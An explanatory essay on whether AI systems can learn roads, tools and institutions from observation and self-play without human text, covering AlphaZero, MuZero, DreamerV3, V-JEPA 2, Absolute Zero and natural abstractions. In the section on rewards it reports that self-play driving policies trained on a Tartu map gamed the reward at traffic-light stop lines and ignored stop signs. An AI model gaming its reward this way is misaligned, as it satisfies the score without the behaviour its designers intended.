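# Whether AI can model human-made environments from physical observation without human-generated data

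## What counts as human-generated data, and what there is to model

Most AI systems that can answer questions about roads, tools, money or laws learned about them from human writing, and a language model trained only on text has never processed an image of a road. Other systems learn by playing games against copies of themselves, by steering simulated cars through simulated streets, or by predicting hidden parts of videos from very large collections. Researchers disagree about whether such systems could work out the structure of the human-made world by observing and acting in it, or whether some of that structure can be learned only from what people have said and written. The human-made world here includes artifacts, which are physical things people make for a purpose, and institutions, which are lasting systems of shared rules and statuses such as money, property or a traffic code.

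Part of the interest is practical, because human text is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, about 0.8 of an English word on average.) The paper projects that developers will be training models on roughly the whole available stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. That date is uncertain, since Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, a summary of the same work, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. AI-written text might fill the gap, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found no definitive evidence that it can fully do so in the main phase of training. Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that the web's video is equivalent to roughly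 1,350 trillion tokens, which helps explain why people look to video as the next source.

Learning without human data might also let AI go beyond what people know. The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data by definition, so a system that only imitates people will not reach them. There is also a safety question about whether withholding human data would keep a system ignorant of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to form models of humans than one trained on human text and video, though they acknowledge that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers.

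### Five levels of access

A claim to have trained a system "without human data" can mean quite different things, depending on how much of a scene, such as a crossroads with a stop sign, the system is given.

| Level of access | What the learner has at the crossroads | Free of human-generated data, strictly? | Free of it, loosely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics alone | No crossroads, only ground, weather, light and moving bodies | Yes | Yes |
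| 2. Artifacts seen without people | The empty junction, with its asphalt, kerbs, paint and sign | Yes | Yes |
| 3. People seen acting | Drivers slowing, stopping and pulling away, with no commentary | No | Yes |
| 4. Interaction with people | The learner drives there too, and other drivers brake, wait or sound the horn | No | Yes |
| 5. The human record | The highway code, driving lessons, labelled photographs, accident reports | No | No |

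The strict and loose readings of "human-generated data" differ over recordings of behaviour. On the strict reading, a video of traffic is human-generated data because people produced the movements in it. On the loose reading, only what people say, write, draw or label to inform others counts, so sensor data from traffic does not count if it has no labels, captions or explanations attached. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about how a system was built and still disagree about whether it learned without human data.

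The categories also overlap. A stop sign carries a word meant to inform drivers, so a photograph of an empty junction with a stop sign contains part of the human record. Limiting the data to artifacts would mean blanking out the lettering, the numbers on speed signs, and probably the painted arrows. Interaction is also hard to separate from language, since a driver who waves another car through is doing something very close to speaking. Silver and Sutton grant in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". Their example is a dog, which learns entirely from experience, although the people it lives with are a large part of that experience.

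*Experience Grounds Language* (2020) set out an earlier ladder of this kind for systems that learn language, with five rungs: a corpus of text, the internet, perception, embodiment and social life. It runs in roughly the opposite direction, because a language learner starts with text and needs experience of the world added. The dispute here is whether a system that starts with observations of the world ever needs text.

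### What there is to learn about a junction

Whether a learner could model the junction depends on which features it has to model. Some are physical, such as an octagonal red plate on a post, a white line across the lane, and kerbs at a certain height. A camera and a depth sensor can detect all of these, and none of them depends on what anybody believes.

Other features concern function, or what the arrangement is good for. Two cars cannot occupy the middle of a crossroads at once, so crossing traffic needs some way to take turns. Function can be observed through outcomes, such as whether cars collide. An agent that loses points for every crash could therefore learn to take turns without anyone describing the practice to it.

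A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because others do. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everybody does the same. The same is true of yielding to the car on the right or to whichever car arrived first. Nothing about the tyres or the asphalt makes one choice better, so an agent could coordinate successfully using a different convention from the people around it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes how driving systems that learn only against copies of themselves can settle on "effective but alien" conventions that do not fit with human drivers.

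The remaining kind of structure is the hardest to see. A constitutive rule creates the activity or status it governs, as the rules of American football create the touchdown and a statute creates legal tender. Traffic law makes a certain red octagon, in a certain place, count as an order to stop. The order typically holds even when there is no other traffic, so a driver who slows to walking pace, sees that both roads are empty and rolls on has broken the rule, though nothing has gone wrong physically and the sign has served its purpose. An identical sign on a bedroom wall binds nobody, and no measurement of the two signs would reveal why. The word on the sign belongs here too, since its letters are connected with braking only by the way people use them.

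A system can learn one of these kinds of structure without another. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes driving policies trained in simulation on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no human driving data. The policies, which are neural networks that turn an agent's observations into actions, negotiated intersections without collisions but disregarded stop signs. They learned the function without the rule, but this is weak evidence that such a learner can't learn the rule. If running a simulated stop sign carried no penalty, the policies had no reason to treat it differently from any other post.

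### Three ways of training a system

A language model starts as a neural network with random numerical settings, called weights. The training software breaks text into tokens, feeds the network a passage, and has it assign a probability to every token that might come next. It then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across a large body of text; Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the largest training sets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. This phase, called pre-training, is followed by post-training, in which developers refine the model with example answers and with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Everything a text-only model knows about stop signs came from people's words. Spiegel (2025), in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, points out that people refined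 their concepts over hundreds of thousands of years and that such models train only on the end result.

A self-supervised video model also learns by prediction, but from unlabelled footage. Its designers hide part of the data and train the model to fill it in from the rest. In *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), the training software cuts each clip into small blocks, two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and removes some of them. One network, the encoder, turns the remaining blocks into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise their content. Another, the predictor, predicts the vectors for the missing blocks. The loss is the absolute difference between those predictions and the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full clip. The slow copy is meant to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same vector and prediction becomes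 trivially perfect. Because the model predicts summaries rather than pixels, it can leave out details such as the position of every leaf on a tree and capture what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. Adding a robot's actions to the inputs turns such a predictor into a world model, a learned predictor of what an environment will do next.

In self-play, an agent improves by acting in a simulator against or alongside copies of itself. It starts by acting more or less at random. The simulator returns a reward, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to reward more likely. When the agent is a simulated car, the other cars run the same policy or an earlier version of it. *TerraZero* (2026) credits this arrangement with creating an automatic curriculum, in which the traffic improves along with the policy and harder situations arise without anyone designing them. Self-play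 also produced strong players of Go and the video game Dota. It does not fit neatly into any of the five levels of access, because the agent observes a program written by people rather than the physical world.

### How human knowledge gets in anyway

When developers call a system free of human data, they usually mean that it wasn't trained on examples of people doing the task. Human knowledge can still enter in several other ways, most obviously through the simulator's rules. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, was trained without human games, but its programmers gave it the rules, including the rule for what counts as winning. Those rules make up most of a board game as a human institution. AlphaZero is therefore evidence of how much good play a learner can recover from the rules, but it is little evidence of whether a learner could recover the rules from watching the pieces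 move. The developers of a driving simulator likewise decide what a vehicle can do, what counts as a collision and when a run ends.

Maps are another way for human-generated data to reach a model. A map for a driving simulator typically marks the lanes and the direction of traffic in them, so an agent that receives one doesn't have to discover which side of the road people drive on. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), NOMAD adapts a driving policy to an unfamiliar city through self-play in simulators built from that city's map. It usefully avoids the need for demonstrations from the target city, but surveyors and mapmakers have already recorded much of what is distinctive about the place. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) reports a policy that never saw human data in training and, according to *TerraZero*, trained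 entirely on synthetic maps. Synthetic maps only partly remove the human contribution, because they still follow somebody's idea of what a road network looks like.

Rewards matter at least as much. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two reward schemes for self-play driving. The simple one covers reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, which is close to purely functional. The complex one adds terms for comfort and lane alignment. If an agent trained on the complex scheme keeps to its lane, that is little evidence of what self-play alone can find, because a person chose to reward lane-keeping. Writing a rule into the reward also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns it. The Tartu policies exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, collecting points without the behaviour the points were supposed to encourage.

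Video has no reward function, but people choose what to film and which clips to keep. The training set that Assran and colleagues assembled includes 134,000 hours of YouTube tutorials and well over a million hours of general YouTube video. The team tuned the sampling proportions by hand, so that tutorials supply about 32% of the training samples and general video about 19%, even though the tutorials have less than a tenth as many hours. They also filtered the general video, keeping scenes that resembled four smaller collections, among them Kinetics and EpicKitchen, which show people performing actions. They judged these choices by accuracy on six classification tasks with human labels, where filtering raised the average score by 1.4 points. The labels therefore guided the choice of training data, although the learning rule never used them. Even with the sound off, tutorials are near the border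 between behaviour and the human record, because people film them to show others how to do something.

A pretrained starting point brings in more human-generated data than any of these. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained model and trained it to reason better about code and mathematics "without relying on any external data". The model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees part of this triplet and supplies the rest: the output (deduction), an input that would produce the given output (abduction), or the program itself, from several input-output pairs and a short message (induction). Python checks the answer, and the solver gets one point if it is correct and none otherwise. The proposer gets one minus the solver's average success rate, or nothing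 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The reward is therefore highest for difficult tasks that the solver sometimes completes. Zhao and colleagues seeded the process with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

A version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with seven billion weights, averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics benchmarks, up from 40.2. That is 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison. The earlier models had trained on thousands of problems that people had curated, while the results table lists the amount of data for this version as 0.

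But the published algorithm requires a pretrained language model. Qwen2.5 had already learned Python, English and a good deal of mathematics from human text. It could already invent a sensible programming exercise, and Zhao and colleagues remark that it could have started the loop without the seed program. No person wrote the exercises, so "zero" is accurate for them, but nearly everything the model needed to write them came from human text. The gains also varied with the starting model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B, which began at only 16.0, gained 3.2. These comparisons mix the size of a model with what it learned in pre-training, so they cannot isolate the contribution of human text. Running the same loop from random weights would isolate it, but every model that Zhao and colleagues list for their experiments was pretrained.

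## The view that a learner's own experience is enough

Some researchers think an AI system could learn what it needs to know by acting in the world and observing the results, without first training on human text. The best-known defenders of this view are David Silver, who helped build AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

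### Why imitation might have a ceiling

A model that learns by imitation is scored on how closely it matches what a person would have produced, even when the person was wrong. Silver and Sutton illustrate this with the history of physics. A system that imitated human reasoning might have explained a physical event through spirits 5,000 years ago and through God 1,000 years ago. It would have used Newton's mechanics 300 years ago and quantum mechanics 50 years ago. People moved from each stage to the next by making predictions, running experiments and changing their theories when the predictions failed, and better imitation would not have produced the same changes.

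Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to rewards. If a human rater scores a cake recipe by reading it, the system can only learn to write recipes that look good to the rater. Someone who bakes the cake and eats it can judge the cake itself. Silver and Sutton call this second kind of reward grounded, because it comes from the consequences of an action. Their other examples include a user's heart rate for a fitness agent and exam results for an agent that teaches Spanish. Their ideal learner therefore acts among people for months or years and learns from what follows, which is the fourth level of access in the table above. That counts as learning without human-generated data only on the loose reading.

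The best evidence that imitating humans limits a learner comes from Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained to predict human experts' moves and the other trained by self-play. The first was better at predicting human moves, but the second beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. Human experts had left a good deal of strong play undiscovered, and a network could not learn it by copying them.

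A system can still start with human data on this view. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by trial and error. Sutton is more sceptical of starting this way. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that because they have no goal in the world, nothing that happens there can show them they were wrong. He takes animals as his model, since a squirrel learns to live in a wood without anyone giving it examples of correct behaviour. Gu's notes on one of Sutton's talks (2025, in *The Era of Experience*) record a milder position, that language models are good interfaces to knowledge and reinforcement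 learning is the core of intelligence.

Silver and Sutton argue that a system needs experience to go beyond human knowledge. For stop signs and money, being limited to human knowledge hardly matters, because people already know what a stop sign requires and a perfect imitator of people would know it too. Their argument could be entirely right without showing whether a system that starts with nothing can learn from experience what people know about their own arrangements.

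Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on the stronger claim. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*, reports that the London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six new "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. None of this is evidence that the approach works, so the case has to rest on earlier systems, mainly AlphaZero, which Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) describes as the principal reference for the new project.

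### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For each position, the network outputs a policy, p, which assigns a probability to each possible next move, and a value, v, which estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At the start of training the weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. In each one it walks down a tree of possible moves, at every step choosing the move with the highest score, Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, n is how many times the search has tried the move, N is how many times it has tried all the moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy likes and that the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches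 a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path.
2. **Play.** The share of visits that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because the search has looked at what happens after each move. The program picks a move using π, and the same procedure then chooses the reply for the other side. At the end, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
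3. **Update.** The training software takes positions from recent games and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss L = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖². The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second, summed over moves, pulls the policy towards the search's probabilities. The last discourages large weights, with λ setting how strongly.

Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the move wins material and visits it in 480 of the 800 simulations. Then π for that move is 60%, and the update raises the network's probability from 5% towards 60%. The next search starts from a better guess and can look further ahead with the same 800 simulations. In the version studied in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), this cycle ran for a million updates of 4,096 positions each,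 and the self-play games switched to the latest copy of the network after every thousand updates.

The rules that the programmers supplied determine who has won, and this loop also uses them in the search and in the network's inputs and outputs. The search can look ahead only because a program supplies the position that follows each move. The network's inputs include grids that record castling rights and count repeated positions, and its outputs list 73 kinds of move from each square, including knight moves and promotion to a piece other than a queen.

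### AlphaZero's chess and five centuries of human chess

Chess offers an unusual chance to compare a self-taught system with people, because players have written down their games since the fifteenth century. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked inside the network at many points in training to see whether ideas from human chess had appeared there.

They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as whether a player has both bishops or how exposed the king is. Many came from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the team wrote another 116. For each concept, they trained a linear model, or probe, to predict its value from the activity of one layer of the network. They kept the probes simple so that a good prediction would reflect what the network had computed rather than computation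 learned by the probe. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

AlphaZero's network represented many human chess concepts. By 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth of its 20 layers could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. When the team used the difference in piece counts to predict AlphaZero's value estimates, the weights for each piece settled near the values that beginners learn from books. The concepts also emerged in a familiar order, with material mattering first, from about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility becoming important from about 32,000. Kramnik saw a similar progression in sample games before he had seen these measurements. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

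The match was incomplete, since probes for several concepts, many of them about pawns, did poorly or failed. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe establishes a correlation and can't show that the network uses the concept. They could also look only for concepts that people had already named.

Human players' first moves became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less varied. White has 20 possible first moves, and the team measured how widely choices were spread among them in bits, where 4.32 means that all 20 are equally likely and 0 means that everyone plays the same one. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, the figure was 0.33 bits, because nearly everybody began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play as people gradually found alternatives. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits and fell to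 between 2.76 and 3.02 in three runs as it discarded bad moves. Part of this contrast comes from the set-up, since a network that starts at the maximum can only go down.

In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move: a pawn move that challenges White's bishop, and a knight move known as the Berlin defence. Human experts long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred the pawn move, although the two replies are about equally good in theory.

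In run after run, the system learned the parts of chess that follow from the rules, but its choice between two equally good moves depended on chance. A queen is worth more than a knight because of how the rules let them move, and any strong player has to discover this. The rules don't settle the choice of defence in this way. An opening isn't quite a convention, since Black can play the Berlin defence without White's agreement. But the result suggests that if a system had to arrive at a real convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, without seeing what people do, its choice would also depend on chance.

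Self-play also produced knowledge that people lacked. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that do not occur in human games, and extracted new concepts from them. Four top grandmasters studied example positions for these concepts and became better at finding the right moves in similar ones. This supports Silver and Sutton's claim that human data limits what AI can learn, at least for a game whose rules the learner already has.

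### Learning the rules by playing

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, lacks part of that advantage. In *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the rules program from the search and had the system learn a replacement. One function turns the observed position into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. A second takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third computes a policy and a value from each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The search then runs entirely on hidden states.

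To train MuZero's model, the software takes a position from a past game and feeds the model the next five moves the system played. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted value with the later outcome, and the predicted policy with the search's probabilities. The model's functions are trained together, so a hidden state comes to hold whatever helps with those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same method set a new record across 57 Atari video games without being given their rules.

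MuZero provides better evidence than AlphaZero about learning human-made structure, because it learned the consequences of chess moves, which humans invented, well enough to plan with them. But its training loss doesn't require the hidden state to correspond to a legal board, so the model may be accurate only where accuracy affects the result. MuZero also learned from games in which a program always enforced the rules. Outside the search, that program listed the legal moves in the actual position, stopped the game at checkmate and reported who had won.

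### Finding diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools, is a harder test because the learner sees a landscape and has to find its own way around. The game generates a new world each time. To get a diamond, a player must collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, use the pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. The game's designers invented these dependencies, so they are a small technology with rules made by people.

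OpenAI used human play to train a Minecraft agent in *Video PreTraining* (Baker and colleagues, 2022). The company paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. The team used these recordings to train a model that infers a player's action from the frames before and after it, then used that model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web. They trained an agent to imitate the labelled play and improved it with reinforcement learning. The final agent made a diamond pickaxe, which requires three diamonds, in 2.5% of episodes. When the team ran the same reinforcement learning from random weights, the agent earned almost no reward, which seemed to show that human play was necessary.

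*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes DreamerV3, a system that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human-generated data. It trains three networks together. The world model compresses each image and other inputs, such as the inventory's contents, into a code, and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the original inputs, which stops the code from discarding too much information. The critic estimates future reward, and the actor chooses actions. Both improve by training on short sequences that the world model generates, so the system can practise on thousands of imagined continuations of one real experience.

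In each episode, the agent received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent that the team trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's speed of 20 steps a second. None of the other algorithms the team ran in the same environment found one, though some got as far as the iron pickaxe. Each DreamerV3 agent trained for about nine days on one graphics processor, with the same settings that the team used on more than 150 other tasks.

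The two projects faced different tasks, so their results don't show that human play is useless. OpenAI's agent moved a mouse around the crafting screen as a person would, and its target came later in the game. DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions, including direct commands to craft particular items, and blocks broke much faster than usual in its version of the game. Finding a diamond at least once during training is also easier than finding one reliably. The *Nature* result still refutes the idea that a learner needs human demonstrations to get through a long chain of human-designed steps.

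### Whether the human structure was an input

Critics can reply that in each of these cases people had already supplied the structure that the system seemed to discover.

| System | Rules used in planning | Available actions | What earned reward | Human play used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Given as a program | Legal moves | Winning | None |
| MuZero, in board games | Learned | Legal moves in the actual position | Winning | None |
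| DreamerV3, in Minecraft | Learned | A menu that included named crafting commands | 12 items on the way to a diamond | None |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent | No explicit planning | Keyboard and mouse | Items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, after imitation | About 2,000 hours with recorded actions and 70,000 hours of video |

The rewards are the most obvious human input. DreamerV3's 12 items are close to a list of directions, since an agent that gets a point for a furnace does not have to discover that furnaces are worth having. David Li, a co-founder of the start-up Induction Labs, has a similar worry. In IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, he says researchers still rely too heavily on people to build the environments where agents learn. His company let a model explore a computer terminal by itself and reports that it reached up to five times as many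 different states as a fixed strategy did. The company then trained a world model of the terminal on that experience alone. The article is promotional, and the figures are the company's own. The claim of no human supervision covers only that stage of training, not what the exploring model had learned beforehand.

But the objection treats two kinds of human input as one. A reward for making a furnace and a command that crafts a pickaxe both direct the learner towards the answer, while a rule that simply operates in the environment does not. DreamerV3 had to learn that stone can be mined only with a pickaxe, and it would be strange to disqualify the result because somebody designed that rule. Real cities also contain rules that people designed. A learner there would encounter locked doors, prices, parking fines and angry drivers, all of which affect what it can do next.

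Silver and Sutton could give roughly this reply. They grant that earlier reinforcement learning never moved successfully from simulators, which pose closed problems with precise rewards, to reality, where goals are many and hard to define. They propose richer experience as the solution, with long streams of interaction and rewards drawn from measurements of the world. On this view, nobody would need to put the human-made structure into the training program, because the learner would encounter it in the world. They also believe that current technology, with the right algorithms, "already provides a sufficiently powerful foundation".

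The reply is reasonable, but the existing results give it only limited support, because a real institution is harder to learn from than a game program. Chess software prevents illegal moves, whereas a car can roll through a stop sign, usually without consequence, though a fine may arrive by post two weeks later. A learner would have to connect the fine with one moment at one junction, and might learn to watch for police cars without learning that it must stop. Games also allow a great deal of practice. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself, and each DreamerV3 agent died and restarted as often as it needed to. A physical agent has to learn in real time, and people would not tolerate that many mistakes on their roads.

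Simulation removes the limit on practice, but the institutions still have to come from somewhere. Ineffable seems to be taking this route, judging by the Fast AI Jobs listing *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. If its programmers write money and traffic law into a simulated universe, they are again supplying those institutions as inputs. If they leave them out, the agents may well develop ways to trade and take turns, but the Ruy Lopez result gives a reason to doubt that these would match ours in their arbitrary details. Experiments on self-play in coordination games and on simulated driving test this more directly than chess can. In the physical world, none of the systems described here started from random weights and learned even one human institution by operating among people who follow it.

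## The view that human-made things are natural concepts for any learner

Silver and Sutton's argument about how a system could learn from experience doesn't explain why the system should end up with concepts like ours. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, offers a reason with his natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself makes certain summaries useful, so many different kinds of learner will find the same ones. If this also applies to human-made things, a system could learn the concept of a car by watching cars, and would need people only to tell it the word.

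In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that many kinds of agent under selection pressure in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions people use. The third is that they come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance, which is a small part of the information in any chunk of the world.

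Wentworth's example is a water bottle. It contains roughly 6 × 10²³ particles, but a person across the room can summarise where it is with six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. A hinged lid adds a few more. Noise wipes out nearly everything else before it reaches the other side of the room. Wentworth has proved a version of this, the telephone theorem, for worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. If a series of nested shells surrounds the bottle, any influence it has on the outside must cross all of them. The only information that still matters far away is what passes from shell to shell with almost no loss.

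This theorem describes only the environment, not the learners. When the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked which agents would converge, Wentworth said the mathematics did not yet address the question.

He uses children as evidence about learners. There are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else that finding the right one by brute force would take more than 2 to the power of a million labelled examples. A small child needs one or two. The child must therefore start with a short list of things a word could mean, and only has to pick one of them on hearing the word. This is good evidence that people form many concepts by observation before they have the words, but weaker evidence that any learner would have the same short list, because all children have human senses, bodies and evolutionary history.

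### The two conditions for a natural latent

A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the bias of a coin behind a series of flips. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one learner can be sure that another learner's latents contain its own. Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make identical predictions about them, but their internal models may be completely different. Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions.

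1. Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows Λ, the first part tells her nothing more about the second.
2. Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is small. Alice can work out Λ from either part by itself.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is the standard example. Two well-separated chunks of the gas give the same temperature reading, and an observer who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from the movements of those in the other.

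Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is natural, any latent Bob uses to fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂ also determines Λ. The two parts are independent given Bob's latent, so it must contain any information they share. That includes Λ, because each part reveals Λ by itself. The converse also holds. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure that his latent determines Λ only if each part reveals Λ. When the conditions hold approximately, Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ, where ε₁ is the error in mediation and ε₂ is the error in redundancy.

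Suppose two car parks are each full of cars of the same model. X₁ and X₂ are everything a learner can observe in the first and second car park respectively, and Λ is the cars' design, including body shape and pedal positions. Mediation roughly holds, because once the learner knows the design, seeing a dented door in one car park doesn't help it predict the state of the doors in the other. Redundancy requires more than one car in each car park, since any single car may be unusual.

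Suppose the factory fitted one of two bumpers, which the learner considers equally likely, and one owner in ten has swapped the original for the other kind. The learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the factory's choice. Seeing one car reduces this to 0.47 bits, and seeing nine reduces it to about 0.005. So with nine cars in each car park, any other learner that fully explains the resemblance between the car parks has a latent that leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the factory's choice. With one car in each, the bound is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing.

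The design may not explain everything the car parks share. If both are in Britain, nearly all the steering wheels are on the right, and a full explanation also needs a latent variable for the country. Learning conventions by observation therefore differs from learning them by self-play. AlphaZero's choice of defence in the Ruy Lopez came down to chance, but a learner that observes a country's cars doesn't have to choose a side of the road, because almost any group of them shows which side people there drive on.

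The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions and on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. Natural latents also don't always exist. Even when Bob's latent determines the design, this doesn't show that he has the concept of a car, since a complete video of the first car park also determines the design, and storing a video doesn't require that concept. Wentworth and Lorell respond informally that a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection, so they expect that learners with limited capacity will often tend to represent it. That expectation is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

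### Why human-made things might be easier to learn

Judged by how closely its instances resemble one another, a car is a better candidate for a natural concept than a tree. A factory makes thousands of copies of one design, and its engineers work to remove the differences between them. Oaks in the same forest vary more because each has its own genes and grew in different wind and shade.

People also arrange their surroundings to make them easy to act in. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, the AI researchers Agre and Horswill (1997) use the word "lifeworld" for an environment described in terms of the customary ways of acting in it. Shoppers don't have to remember where a particular shop keeps its butter, because they can recognise the dairy section from a distance. Handles look suitable for gripping. People can usually treat objects that look the same as interchangeable, because makers tend to mark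 the differences that matter. Gas companies add a smell to natural gas so that leaks are obvious. On an assembly line, an object's position shows workers what to do to it next.

Agre and Horswill wanted to explain how agents can get by with little memory and reasoning, and these examples don't test what a learner could discover. But an arrangement that leaves its users with less to remember should also leave an observer with less to model. If butter could be anywhere in the shop, a learner would need a separate fact for every shop. Shopkeepers reduce what it has to learn by keeping butter in a predictable place.

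On this view, even laws can be natural concepts, although people invent them and can change them at will. The police, the courts and most drivers act on the same traffic law, so any large group of them provides information about it, and an observer can't change that by choosing different concepts. Minivans and pickup trucks are a simpler case. Manufacturers could blur the two categories by building every kind of vehicle in between, but that would mean changing what is on the roads. The argument works best for laws that people obey. If most drivers roll slowly through stop signs, their behaviour is evidence for a rule about slowing down instead.

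The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes what a learner would gain from such concepts. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. In an earlier essay, *True Believers*, he imagines Martians who can predict human beings entirely from physics. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But they have missed something real if they do not see that he could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, using quite different movements.

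Dennett's Martians already predict everything that happens correctly, so they don't need the concept of a share order to improve their predictions. They need it only to see what would have happened if the broker had sent a letter instead of telephoning. An actual learner also needs the concept to predict what does happen, because it can't track every particle and has no practical alternative. This is why the limits on a learner's memory and computing power matter so much to Wentworth's case. The order is also harder for an actual learner to discover, because the Martians can observe the whole market, while a camera in the broker's office would record only a man talking on the telephone.

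### Why they might be harder

Agre and Horswill point out that a windowsill or the space under a chair means something different to a cat than to a person, even in the same kitchen. People make things to suit human bodies and purposes, so a learner that shares neither may have no reason to sort objects as people do.

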